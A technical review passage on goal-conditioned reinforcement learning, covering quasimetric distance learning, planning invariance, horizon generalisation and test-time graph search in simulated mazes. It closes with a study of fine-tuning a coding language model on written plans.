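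The quality of a chain also depends on each of its hops. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, observe that QRL restricts distances only along the transitions in its data, so the network has to guess the distances for other movements. A car, for example, cannot slide sideways, but it can end up slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. Their method, ReQRL, estimates what such short manoeuvres can achieve and uses the estimate to limit how steeply the learned distance may change, with a separate condition at walls. It achieves higher success rates than QRL on most tasks in OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to navigate and handle objects from fixed recordings.

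### How far imperfect generalisation goes

Theorem 2 is all or nothing, but a trained network's success rate usually declines with distance to the goal. Myers and colleagues describe this decline with the horizon parameter η, the fraction of the success rate that remains when the distance doubles. If a policy always succeeds up to some distance d, its success rate is η at 2d, η² at 4d and η³ at 8d.

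They define the policy's reach as the area under the curve of success rate against distance. For the worst case, assume that success never rises with distance and count each band at the success rate of its far end. The band from 1 to 2 units has width 1 and contributes η, the band from 2 to 4 has width 2 and contributes 2η², and the band from 4 to 8 contributes 4η³. With the first unit, this gives

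reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η(1 + 2η + (2η)² + …) = 1 + η/(1 − 2η) for η below ½.

When η = 0.1, the reach is 1 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.125, hardly better than with no generalisation. When η = 0.4, it is 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3, and when η = 0.49, it is 25.5. The threshold is ½ because each band is twice as wide as the one before it and has η times the success rate, so its contribution is 2η times as large. At η = ½, every band adds the same amount, and the sum grows without limit.

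A policy with infinite reach can still be unreliable. With η = ½, the success rate is 12.5% at 8 units and about 1.6% at 64. Even with η = 0.8, it is only about 26% at 64 units.

The assumption that η stays constant is also optimistic. Suppose an agent has an independent 0.9 probability of completing each unit of a journey. Its success rate over m units is then 0.9^m, and each doubling of the distance squares that rate, so η is 0.9 for the doubling from 1 to 2 units but only 0.43 for the doubling from 8 to 16. The reach is finite for any per-unit probability below 1. The values that Myers and colleagues measured on simulated robots also fall as the distance grows, so a single η measured over short distances can be a poor predictor of success over long ones.

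### Consistency from the architecture and from updates

A quasimetric architecture obeys the triangle inequality whatever its weights are, even before training. One design turns each state into a list of numbers and builds the distance from terms of the form max(0, x − y), where x and y are corresponding numbers for the start and the goal. If x is 5 and y is 2, the term is 3. Swapping the start and goal makes it 0, so the distance can be asymmetric. Each term obeys the triangle inequality, and so do sums and maxima of such terms.

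Myers and colleagues connect these architectures to path relaxation, the core operation in Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It replaces d(s, g) with the minimum over w of the planner's sum, d(s, w) + d(w, g). Path relaxation leaves a quasimetric unchanged, and they conclude that quasimetric architectures should in theory generalise over the horizon. The truncated distance is a counterexample, because it is also a quasimetric. Path relaxation can only shorten distances, so it corrects estimates that are too long, such as travel times from a wandering agent, but cannot correct those that are too short.

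Temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning, can correct both overestimates and underestimates. It moves the estimate for a state towards one step plus the estimate for the next state. In the truncated example, the estimate from 0 to 9 moves from 3 to 1 + 3 = 4. A full round of updates raises the cap from 3 to 4 for all pairs, the next round raises it to 5, and after six rounds every distance is correct. This is why Myers and colleagues expect temporal-difference learning to achieve planning invariance when a table stores the values. But correct information travels only one step per round. In a network, each estimate also inherits the errors of the next one, and these can accumulate over a long route.

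Combining the two approaches requires care. During training, temporal-difference methods often have to estimate how long the current, imperfect policy takes to reach a goal. Suppose that policy needs 10 steps to reach the gap in the wall and 20 from there to the exit, but wanders for 50 steps when it aims for the exit directly. A planner would help this kind of policy, but the three step counts violate the triangle inequality, so a quasimetric network cannot represent them all.

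Wang and colleagues got mixed results in practice when they combined temporal-difference learning with a quasimetric architecture. On a simulated car that had to reach nine different states, the architecture raised Q-learning's score from 22 to about 86 out of 100, about the same as QRL's. On harder tasks with a simulated robot arm, the combination was among the worst methods they tested.

### Starting from distances that are too long

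Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, introduce Temporal Metric Distillation, or TMD, which starts with overestimates and shortens them. It first learns distances from how soon states follow one another in recorded trajectories. These reflect the behaviour of whoever collected the data, so they are never shorter than the optimal distances. TMD then imposes three conditions:

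- The distances obey the triangle inequality, which the architecture guarantees.
- Choosing an action costs nothing, so the distance from a state to the same state with any action chosen is 0.
- The distance to the goal after choosing an action is one step plus the distance from the next state. In environments with randomness, a suitable average over next states takes its place.

Together, the conditions imply that the distance from a state is at most one step plus the distance from the best next state. The network thus learns to prefer the best action without explicitly searching over actions. The paper proves that applying the conditions repeatedly yields the optimal distances if the data cover all states and actions, even when the environment is random.

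The proof depends on its starting point. The truncated distance satisfies all three conditions, and the proof excludes it only because it is shorter than the optimal distance. An experiment in a maze with random teleporters is consistent with this reading. The full method had a success rate of 29.3%. Removing the part that learns from recorded trajectories lowered the rate to 9.8%, a larger drop than removing either of the two conditions that training has to enforce.

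On OGBench, TMD did best where the recordings contained only short trips and the agent had to join them together. In a large maze with a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 23.0% of attempts, compared with 3.5% for QRL. It was not the best method on every task, and its success rate fell to 6.3% in the giant version of the maze.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, address the slow spread of information in one-step updates. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), picks a later state from the same recording, say 20 steps ahead. It then moves the current state's estimated distance to the goal towards 20 steps plus the later state's estimated distance, so information about the goal travels 20 steps in one update. If the recording includes a detour, so does the estimate, and the quasimetric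 architecture can remove it only if the data contain a shorter chain. MQE's theoretical guarantee is therefore weaker than TMD's. With a table in place of a network, its policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, but not necessarily optimal.

In the giant humanoid maze, MQE had a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 6.3% for TMD and 0% for a version of MQE restricted to one-step updates. Zheng and colleagues also built a "colossal" maze that takes a four-legged robot up to 4,000 steps to cross. After training on recordings of trips only 4 metres long, MQE succeeded in 27.6% of attempts, while none of the seven other methods exceeded 0.5%. In several manipulation tasks with camera images, however, MQE did clearly worse than HIQL, which uses a separate policy to choose intermediate goals. Explicit waypoints apparently still helped in those tasks, but a comparison between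 two training methods cannot show how much a planner would add to MQE's own policy.

They also tested MQE on a real robot arm that had learned from recordings of single tasks, such as placing one object on a plate. The goal was a single image of the final arrangement, and the arm had to move between one and four objects to match it. It succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. The best competing method succeeded in 10, 6, 1 and 0. If the number of objects is treated as a measure of distance, MQE kept 83% of its success rate when the distance doubled from one object to two, but only 20% when it doubled again. Fifteen trials per task give only rough estimates, but from three objects onwards the success rate fell faster than it would if each object failed independently at the single-object rate, which would give about 6 successes with four objects.

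## Measuring planning invariance in mazes

Researchers measure planning invariance by testing one trained policy with either the final goal or a planner's waypoints as its input. Suppose the policy succeeds in 40% of attempts without the planner and 80% with it. The planner gain is 40 percentage points. The retained fraction, which is success without the planner divided by success with it, is 0.5. A planning-invariant policy has a gain of 0 and a retained fraction of 1.

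### An early comparison

Zhang, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *C-Planning*, made such a comparison about three years before Myers and colleagues gave the property its name. Their method plans only while the agent is gathering experience. The agent heads for one or more waypoints before it heads for the goal, and the training updates are those of an older method, C-Learning. C-Learning trains a classifier, C(s, g), to estimate the probability that g is a state the agent reached some time after s and not a state drawn at random. C-Planning picks each waypoint w from past experience with a probability proportional to

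C(s, w)/(1 − C(s, w)) × C(w, g)/(1 − C(w, g)).

A waypoint that scores 0.8 on both legs has a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.5 has a weight of 9 × 1 = 9. The agent therefore tends to practise trips whose legs are both manageable.

After training, Zhang and colleagues tested the policy with and without SoRB, a graph search over states from past experience. The tasks required a robot arm to reach a point, push an object, or push an object around a wall. The search did not improve performance, and they concluded that the policy had already "internalized" the planning. The policy also ran 4.7 times faster without the search than with a search over 16 waypoints. Their conclusion concerns only the functional question, because they did not look for plans inside the network.

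The result is ambiguous even as an answer to the functional question, because the search may not have been much use on these tasks. In two-dimensional mazes, SoRB helped a policy trained with C-Learning alone. On three harder tasks in which the arm had to handle several objects, it didn't help that policy either. The comparison would have been more informative in the mazes, where the search was known to be useful. SoRB also estimated distances with the same kind of classifier that trained the policy, so the two could share errors. The plots show how close the agent or object came to the goal, but Myers and colleagues, who cite the experiment as a hint of planning invariance, describe it as a comparison of success rates.

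### A repeatable procedure

Myers and colleagues made the comparison in a maze small enough for an exact planner. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and nothing is random except its own choices. The simplest version of the experiment stores distances in a table:

1. Let an agent wander at random and record 3,000 trajectories of 50 steps each.
2. For each pair of squares, average the number of steps the agent took to get from one to the other. Build a policy that favours actions with a short estimated distance to the goal.
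3. Draw 1,000 start-goal pairs at random and group them by the length of the shortest path.
4. Run the policy on distant pairs with the final goal as its input, and record how often it succeeds.
5. Run it again with waypoints. At every step, use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the squares about halfway to the goal, pick one at random, and give it to the policy as its goal.
6. Compare the two success rates.

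A square counts as halfway if its distance from the agent and its distance to the goal are both within one step of half the shortest path's length. Only 14% of all start-goal pairs occur together in any trajectory in the data, so about 860 of the 1,000 test pairs should be ones that no single trajectory connects. To reach the goal in those cases, the policy has to combine pieces of different trajectories.

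Both runs should use the same policy, maze and step limit, so that any systematic difference in success comes from the goal input. The planner uses the true map, so it can't share the policy's mistakes as SoRB could.

Giving the planner the true map also makes planner gain harder to interpret, because the gain then reflects both the policy's missing knowledge of the maze and its failure to combine what it does know. A planner restricted to what the policy had learned would come closer to isolating that failure.

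The planner always aims halfway to the goal, so for a goal 40 steps away, the first waypoint is about 20 steps away. A planner with closer waypoints might reveal a larger gain. When the agent is within two steps of the goal, its own square also satisfies the halfway condition, so it is safer to exclude that square.

The policy's randomness also matters, because a policy that often moves at random can fail on long trips whatever its goal input is. Myers and colleagues give the policy a "temperature" of 0.1 but print the action probabilities as proportional to e^(−0.1d), where d is the distance. Under that formula, an action that leaves the agent one step closer to the goal than another is only about 1.1 times as likely. A temperature of 0.1 usually means e^(−d/0.1), which would make that action about 22,000 times as likely. Anyone who repeats the experiment first needs to settle which formula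 to use.

Small gains may also be due to chance, which can easily produce a difference of 4 percentage points between two runs with 1,000 independent attempts each and success rates near 50%. Chance differences can be larger if only some of the pairs are distant enough to count.

### Filling in the missing distances

Myers and colleagues compared the table of averages from the random trajectories with a version updated by path relaxation until nothing changed. Suppose the random agent took 18 steps on average from a corner to a doorway and 24 from the doorway to the exit, but never went from the corner to the exit in one trajectory. Path relaxation gives the missing corner-to-exit entry a distance of at most 42.

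That number may be far above the length of the shortest path, because the agent was wandering. But the policy only has to rank the squares next to the agent, and overestimated distances can still put them in the right order.

With path relaxation, the policy succeeded almost as often on distant goals as on nearby ones, and the planner did not improve its performance. Without path relaxation, success fell with distance and the policy was less invariant to planning. Myers and colleagues remark that the first result makes intuitive sense. Path relaxation amounts to a shortest-path search, so a second search adds little.

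The tabular experiment is therefore most useful as a check on the measurement. The comparison distinguishes a policy that has planned distances by construction from one that does not. The experiment also includes a policy that the planner helps on the same task, which the robot-arm experiment lacked. It provides little evidence about whether training can produce planned distances without path relaxation.

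### The neural version

For that question, Myers and colleagues replaced the table with small neural networks, which had two hidden layers of 32 units and represented each state with 16 numbers. They trained the networks with contrastive reinforcement learning, a 2022 method by Eysenbach and colleagues. Each training batch contains 256 examples, each consisting of a state, an action and a state that the agent reached later. The network learns to match each state and action with the later state by assigning short distances to true pairs and long distances to false ones.

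The model can be trained on this problem in either direction. The forward loss trains it to identify which of the 256 later states followed a given state and action. The backward loss trains it to identify which state and action came before a given later state. A symmetric loss combines the two.

The networks also differed in how they computed a distance:

- The least constrained architecture feeds the start and goal into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network whose output need not obey the triangle inequality.
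- The L2 architecture uses two encoders, φ for the start and ψ for the goal, and takes the Euclidean distance ‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖.
- CMD-1, short for contrastive metric distillation, uses a quasimetric architecture, the metric residual network. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, this network adds a Euclidean distance, which is the same in both directions, to asymmetric terms of the form max(0, x − y).

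Three of the five trained combinations used the L2 architecture, each with a different loss. The other two, the MLP and CMD-1, both used the backward loss, so the cleanest comparison of architectures is between the three networks trained with that loss.

CMD-1 generalised best to distant goals and was the most invariant to planning. The L2 networks came next, and the MLP was worst on both measures. Myers and colleagues infer that a policy can be somewhat invariant to planning even without a quasimetric architecture.

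The L2 formula suggests one reason. By the ordinary triangle inequality for Euclidean distances,

‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖ ≤ ‖φ(s) − ψ(w)‖ + ‖φ(w) − ψ(w)‖ + ‖φ(w) − ψ(g)‖.

The middle term measures how differently the two encoders represent the waypoint. If the two representations are nearly the same, the learned distance nearly satisfies the triangle inequality, whereas the MLP has no comparable constraint.

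The maze also suits the L2 architecture, because an agent can undo any step by moving the other way, so the true distances are symmetric. A maze with one-way ledges would test whether the asymmetric part of CMD-1 gives a further advantage. The walls never move, so the experiment does not test how the policies perform in new layouts.

### How strong is the correlation?

Myers and colleagues plotted each method's retained fraction against its horizon parameter η. This parameter is the share of the success rate that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. It is about 0.5 for the L2 networks and about 0.8 for CMD-1. Across the trained networks, the retained fraction and η rise together. A random policy is an exception because the planner does not improve it, yet it rarely reaches distant goals.

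The paper describes the two quantities as well correlated and takes this as support for Theorem 2, which links planning invariance to horizon generalisation. But the correlation rests on only five trained methods, and three of them are variants of one architecture with about the same η. The comparison is therefore essentially between three architectures, and two unrelated measures would put these in the same order by chance one time in six.

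The measures are not independent either, because success on distant goals without a planner is the numerator of both. Suppose two policies each succeed on 90% of nearby goals, and on 90% of distant goals when they have a planner. Without the planner, the first reaches 45% of the distant goals and the second 72%. If the distant goals are twice as far away as the nearby ones, both η and the retained fraction are 0.5 for the first policy and 0.8 for the second. Plotting one measure against the other would put such policies on a straight line, even though they differ only in their success on distant goals without a planner.

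Using halfway waypoints strengthens this connection, because computing η involves comparing a goal with another half as far away, and the planner replaces the goal with a waypoint half as far away. The two measures should agree under the theorem, so the overlap does not make the plot wrong. But the plot is weaker evidence for the theorem than a correlation between two separate measurements would be. A stronger test would check whether the policy's actions for goals and waypoints agree, and whether that agreement predicts success over longer distances. It would also need many more networks, trained in several mazes.

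### Longer distances without a planner

Myers and colleagues then measured horizon generalisation, but not planner gain, in simulated robots. In the first experiment, the ant, a four-legged robot, trained on goals at most 10 metres away and then faced goals up to 30 metres away. The ant receives 27 numbers as observations and controls eight joints. They compared CMD-1, the three L2 networks and soft actor-critic, a standard method that uses temporal-difference learning. Both the learning method and the architecture affected how quickly success declined, and no method generalised perfectly.

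They then put the ant in a winding, S-shaped corridor and ran a similar test with a simulated humanoid. Training again stopped at 10 metres. The values of η compare success at each distance with success at twice that distance, for CMD-1 and for contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) with the L2 architecture and backward loss:

| Distances compared | Ant maze, CMD-1 | Ant maze, CRL | Humanoid, CMD-1 | Humanoid, CRL |
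|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 m and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first row lies within the training range, so only the other two rows test generalisation. The advantage of CMD-1 is very large in the ant maze between 15 and 30 metres but modest for the humanoid. Each value is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the robot succeeded. An η of 0.25 could mean that the success rate fell from 80% to 20% or from 8% to 2%.

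A low η on these robots also does not necessarily mean that a planner would help. A humanoid that always walks in the right direction but has a 2% chance of falling in each metre would complete about 60% of 25-metre trips and 36% of 50-metre trips, so its η would be about 0.6. Waypoints would not prevent the falls, so its planner gain would be zero. Measuring how much of the decline in the table comes from poor routes would require adding a planner to these policies.

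Myers and colleagues report one more experiment without a planner, in a long S-shaped grid maze. They trained networks on trajectories of only 10 steps and tested them on goals more than 100 steps away. They tracked the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent a network's prediction for one state is with its prediction for the next. Over ten repetitions, the architecture that did better on distant goals also had the lower Bellman error, although neither network was trained to reduce it. The better architecture is L2 according to the text but CMD according to the figure legend. Either way, the result suggests that consistency between successive predictions accompanies success on distant goals, but it doesn't show which causes the other.

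### Comparing actions directly

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared actions directly to see whether a policy takes the same action for the goal and the waypoint, which success rates do not show. They tested three trained policies that steer a simulated point around walls by pushing it in any direction. Each policy receives a learned direction and distance instead of the goal's coordinates.

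The test used 20,000 start-goal pairs for each policy and kept the agent's state fixed while the target changed. The targets were the final goal, the exact midpoint of a shortest path to it, and a control point off the path that was as far from the start as the midpoint. The test then measured the cosine between the action for the final goal and the action for each of the other two targets. The cosine is 1 if the two actions push in the same direction, 0 if they push at right angles and −1 if they push in opposite directions.

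The average cosine was 0.789 for the midpoint and −0.072 for the control point. The control is needed because a policy that ignored its target would score 1 on both. These policies responded strongly to the target but largely kept their action when the new target lay on the way to the old one. The action for the midpoint pointed within 90 degrees of a best first move in 95.2% of cases, compared with 41.9% for the control point.

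The agreement is still far from exact, since a cosine of 0.789 is an angle of about 38 degrees. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, as when two routes are equally short, and some may come from the change in distance. Swaminathan and colleagues did not also have the agent follow the midpoints all the way to the goal, so the cosine cannot be converted into a planner gain.

Their other measurements show that a network can learn much better distances without its policy reaching more goals. In a U-shaped maze, distances from their method had a rank correlation of 0.756 with true path lengths, compared with 0.471 for ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning. Average success over training was nearly identical, at 0.847 and 0.846.

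## Adding graph search to frozen goal-reaching agents

Small mazes make it easy to compare a policy with and without a planner, but they don't show whether stronger agents already plan well enough on their own. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger comparison in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on recorded data with five existing methods, froze the networks, and added a search that supplies waypoints. They wanted to improve the agents, not measure planning invariance, but they report success rates with and without the search, so planner gain and retained fraction are easy to calculate.

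Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS) takes its distances from the agent's own value function and its map from the agent's training data, so it adds no information that was absent from training, unlike the exact planner in the grid-maze experiment.

### How the search works

1. Convert values into distances. Most of the agents learned from a reward of −1 per step until they reached the goal. The ideal value of a goal d steps away is then V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and solving for d gives log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V). With γ = 0.99, a value of −9.56 means 10 steps.
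2. Build a graph. Sample 4,000 states at random from the training data and estimate the distance between every pair in both directions, which takes about 16 million estimates.
3. Penalise long edges. An edge with predicted length x costs x if x is below a threshold τ, and x × 1000^(x/τ) otherwise.
4. Find a route. Match the start and the goal to their nearest sampled states and run Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm between them, once per attempt.
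5. Choose a waypoint at every step. If the goal is within T predicted steps, the policy aims for the goal. Otherwise it aims for the farthest waypoint ahead on the route that is within T steps, or for the next waypoint if none is that close.

With τ = 24, a 23-step edge has a weight of 23, a 24-step edge 24,000, and a 48-step edge 48 million. The search therefore uses a long edge only when no chain of short ones connects the two states.

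The penalty is necessary because the values barely distinguish between long distances. The ideal values of goals d and d + 1 steps away differ by γ^d, which is 0.90 at 10 steps but only 0.007 at 500. An error of 0.1 in the network's value therefore shifts the distance estimate by about a tenth of a step at 10 steps and by about 15 steps at 500. Larger errors can make two distant parts of a maze look close together. Deleting all long edges would avoid these false shortcuts but can disconnect the graph. When Opryshko and colleagues tried it in one giant maze, 99% of attempts had no route to the goal, and success fell from 78.6% to 2.2%.

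### Large gains, but not everywhere

The tests used OGBench, where a simulated point, ant or humanoid must cross a medium, large or giant maze. Its "navigate" recordings show a noisy expert travelling to random goals. The "stitch" recordings contain only short trips, so the agent must join them. Opryshko and colleagues trained each agent with eight random seeds and gave it 50 attempts at every task.

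The five methods are HIQL, which generates its own intermediate goals; QRL, a quasimetric method; GCIQL, a simpler method with a single policy; SAW, which trains a single policy to imitate behaviour towards waypoints; and OTA, which estimates values on two time scales. The table gives success rates in percent and planner gains in percentage points.

| Agent | Maze and recordings | Without search | With search | Planner gain | Retained fraction |
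|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | Ant, giant, stitch | 1.4 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 0.02 |
| HIQL | Humanoid, giant, stitch | 4.4 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 0.06 |
| HIQL | Ant, giant, navigate | 65.0 | 65.8 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| HIQL | Humanoid, giant, navigate | 16.0 | 85.3 | 69.3 | 0.19 |
| QRL | Point, giant, stitch | 55.3 | 93.2 | 37.9 | 0.59 |
| QRL | Ant, giant, stitch | 2.0 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 0.04 |
| QRL | Ant, giant, navigate | 11.8 | 10.8 | −1.0 | 1.09 |
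| QRL | Ant, medium, stitch | 62.0 | 40.1 | −21.9 | 1.55 |
| SAW | Ant, giant, stitch | 0.0 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 0.00 |
| SAW | Humanoid, giant, stitch | 0.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 0.00 |
| SAW | Ant, giant, navigate | 68.5 | 71.0 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| SAW | Humanoid, giant, navigate | 40.4 | 79.0 | 38.6 | 0.51 |

When HIQL was trained on the ant in mazes of the same size, adding the planner raised success by 77.2 points if the training data lacked long trips and by 0.8 points if they included them. Planning invariance can therefore depend heavily on whether the data contain long trips. Long recordings are not always enough, though, since the search also raised HIQL's success with the humanoid from 16.0% to 85.3% on navigate data.

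HIQL had a retained fraction of 0.99 in the giant ant maze but still failed about a third of the time. When Opryshko and colleagues inspected failed navigation attempts, they found that the policy usually got stuck or overshot on a short hop, a problem that better routes do not fix. They also report tasks on which the search added almost nothing, and they suggest checking in advance for planned routes that contain one very long hop.

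The gains depend on the search settings. For HIQL with the ant on stitch data, τ = 12 and T = 24 gave the 78.6% in the table, whereas τ = 48 and T = 96 gave 1.1%, no better than the policy alone. Opryshko and colleagues chose the settings partly by success rates in trial runs, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. Results also vary between experiments. With τ = 24 and T = 48, the same agent and dataset gave 19% in one experiment and 48% in another. Opryshko and colleagues attribute some of this variation to random changes in start and goal positions. These problems are far too small to account for gains of 70 points, but they make differences of a few points unreliable.

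### Why a quasimetric did not make QRL invariant

In theory, a policy that is greedy for a quasimetric can take the same actions with or without a planner that uses the same distances. When QRL's learned distances violate the triangle inequality, they do so by only 0.001 to 0.002 steps on average. Yet graph search using those distances raised QRL's success rate from 55.3% to 93.2% in the giant point maze.

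This is possible because TTGS penalizes long edges. Without the penalty, the triangle inequality would guarantee that no chain of edges from start to goal is shorter than the direct edge, so the search would gain nothing from intermediate waypoints. With the penalty, the search rejects the direct edge even when it is the shortest path under the learned distance. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover TTGS, and QRL's gain does not contradict the theorem.

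The penalty would help on the line of ten states with a learned distance that stops at 3, where the ordinary planner did not. If TTGS used τ = T = 2, the direct edge from state 0 to state 9 would have a weight of about 95,000, while nine one-step edges would total 9. The policy would then aim two states ahead at a time and reach the goal by the shortest route. Both methods use the same distances, but TTGS relies only on the short ones, which are correct.

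QRL's policy also doesn't necessarily act greedily on its learned distance. Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, note that QRL trains its policy through a learned model of the environment, a step they describe as brittle over long horizons. Their method, ProQ, learns distances with QRL's objective but trains a different controller and adds a shortest-path search over landmarks. In the giant point maze with stitch data, ProQ succeeded in 99% of attempts and QRL in 50%. Because ProQ changes the policy as well as adding a planner, the 49-point difference can't be attributed to the planner alone.

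In one case, the medium ant maze with stitch data, the search also lowered QRL's success rate, from 62.0% to 40.1%, although Opryshko and colleagues write that TTGS falls back on the original policy's behaviour when it cannot help. QRL's large gains in the giant point and ant mazes with stitch data show that it is not planning-invariant in practice. The retained fraction of 1.09 in the giant ant maze with navigate data is only weak evidence for invariance, because QRL failed almost 90% of the time with or without the search.

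### Training a policy to act as it would towards a waypoint

SAW comes closer to training for planning invariance directly. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, start by training a value function V and a helper policy, π_sub, which learns to reach only nearby states. In the mazes, these are 25 steps ahead in the same recording. They then train the final policy π to maximise the average of

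e^(αA(s,a,g)) log π(a | s, g) − e^(βA(s,w,g)) D_KL(π(· | s, g) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w)).

Here s and a are a recorded state and action, w is the state 25 steps later, and g is the goal. The part before the minus sign trains the policy to imitate recorded actions. It gives more weight to actions with a high advantage A(s,a,g), meaning they bring the agent closer to the goal than V predicted.

The part after the minus sign trains the final policy to act, when given the goal, as the helper does when given the waypoint. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and is 0 only if they are identical. The penalty for a difference is larger when the waypoint lies in a useful direction, which SAW measures by the waypoint's advantage, A(s,w,g) = V(w,g) − V(s,g). Zhou and Kao set β to 3 in the mazes, so the same difference is penalized about 20 times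 as much for a waypoint with an advantage of 0.5 as for one with an advantage of −0.5.

If the divergence were 0 for every waypoint on a good route, then π(a | s, g) would equal π_sub(a | s, w). This matches the definition of planning invariance, except that the definition has the same policy on both sides. Zhou and Kao note the connection and describe SAW as implicitly enforcing planning invariance. They add that hierarchical methods such as HIQL have a form of it by construction, because they always act towards a waypoint. HIQL's retained fraction of 0.02 shows how weak that form can be, since a policy that always follows waypoints still gets lost if its own network chooses bad ones.

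Zhou and Kao's maze tests of SAW used only navigate data, and Opryshko and colleagues' results with that data are fairly favourable to SAW. In the medium, large and giant mazes, SAW's retained fraction is 1.01, 0.99 and 0.96 for the ant, and 1.01, 0.73 and 0.51 for the humanoid. With stitch data, the ant's retained fraction is 0.68 in the medium maze, 0.04 in the large one and 0 in the giant one. SAW is close to planning-invariant for the ant when recordings contain long trips, but not in general. Opryshko and colleagues did not tune the search separately for SAW in each maze, so selection of favourable settings is less of a concern here.

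One likely reason for the failures is that SAW takes its waypoints from the same recording as the current state. In stitch data, a recording may end before reaching a distant part of the maze, and its next 25 steps may lead somewhere else. The value function also gives a weak signal about which waypoints are useful when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99, 25 steps of progress raise the ideal value by about 17 when the goal is 50 steps away, but by only 0.19 when it is 500 steps away. Zhou and Kao acknowledge that their approach may need other ways to choose waypoints when the recorded continuations are poor routes to the goal.

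Even so, without the search, SAW did much better than HIQL in the giant humanoid maze with navigate data, scoring 40.4% to HIQL's 16.0%. The search narrowed the gap, with SAW at 79.0% and HIQL at 85.3%. This fits the idea that SAW's training gave the policy part of what a planner would otherwise supply, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

### Local distances that the policy did not exploit

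SAW's largest gain came in the large ant maze with recordings of random exploration, where the search raised success from 1.9% to 91.8%. The search did not change any weights, so the policy must already have been able to make short hops, and the value function must already have contained usable local distances. The policy lacked a way to combine short hops into a long trip. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind often leave useful geometric structure unused.

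The value formula helps explain how the same value function can support a good route but not a good policy. To choose a first step towards a goal 500 steps away, a policy has to learn from value differences of around 0.007, which errors in the network can easily hide. A search can instead add up many distances of 10 or 20 steps, where each step changes the value by more than 0.8. OTA uses a coarser time scale for distant goals, so they are fewer steps away, and its results are consistent with this explanation. In the giant humanoid maze with stitch data, it succeeded in 81.6% of attempts without the search and 88.8% with it, a retained fraction of 0.92, compared with 0.06 for HIQL on the same task.

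A weak signal is only part of the explanation. In the large ant maze with navigate data, Zhou and Kao trained a single policy by scoring actions on their progress towards a nearby waypoint instead of the distant goal. Success rose from 16% to 55%, but HIQL reached 90%. They attribute the remaining difference to the training examples. A recorded action is more likely to be good for reaching a state that soon follows it in the same recording than for reaching a distant goal or a network-generated waypoint.

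Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. They gave trained policies optimal waypoints at a fixed distance and varied how far away the goals had been during training. Policies trained by imitation were much worse at reaching the nearby waypoints when their training goals had been more distant. The decline was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and its size depended on the training objective.

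Their explanation concerns how much a goal reveals about the next action. If the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, then for k′ > k,

I(A_t ; S_(t+k′) | S_t) ≤ I(A_t ; S_(t+k) | S_t),

where I is the information that a later state provides about the current action, given the current state. Suppose a robot has to put three objects in their places. It can do so in up to six orders, all with the same final arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement says little about which object to move first. A picture taken a few seconds later says much more. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on distant goals responded less to the goal input and more to the current state, even when the goal was close.

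This makes the retained fraction harder to use, because training can lower success both with and without a planner. A policy that succeeds in 30% of attempts with or without the planner has a retained fraction of 1, even if training on nearer goals would have raised success with the same planner to 80%. Reports of the fraction therefore need to include the success rate with the planner.

The gains from TTGS also depend on the sampled states, which show where an agent can go. Opryshko and colleagues replaced the value function's distances with straight-line distances between body positions, which ignore walls. HIQL still reached 60.2% with the ant and 72.6% with the humanoid in the giant mazes with stitch data, not far below the 78.6% and 78.1% in the table. Much of the information about the route must therefore have come from the sampled states. Sampling more states also raised the ant's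 success rate, from 29.2% with 125 states to 81.1% with 8,000.

The policy cannot look up these stored states when it acts, so the test compares the policy alone with the same policy given both search and a memory of its training data. A large planner gain shows that the agent's data and short-range skills were good enough for much better performance, but not how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of planning rather than a lack of memory.

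### Fine-tuning a language model on plans

Researchers can make a similar comparison with language models by asking them to write a plan before acting. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, did this with a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, an open model that writes software. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in software projects. In the planning condition, the model explored the code, wrote a plan of at most eight steps, and tried to follow it.

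The original model solved 42.8% of the problems without a plan and 48.2% with one. Thangarajah and colleagues then trained it to imitate the planning phases of 576 successful attempts by another model, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the explicit plan no longer helped. The model solved 53.8% without a plan and 53.2% with one, a difference of three problems.

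Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the plan's lack of benefit to the training examples, which taught the model to write plans but never showed it how to carry them out. When they trained another copy on both planning and execution, it solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one, so an explicit plan still helped. A planner gain of zero may therefore mean that a model cannot use a plan well, rather than that it has internalised planning.

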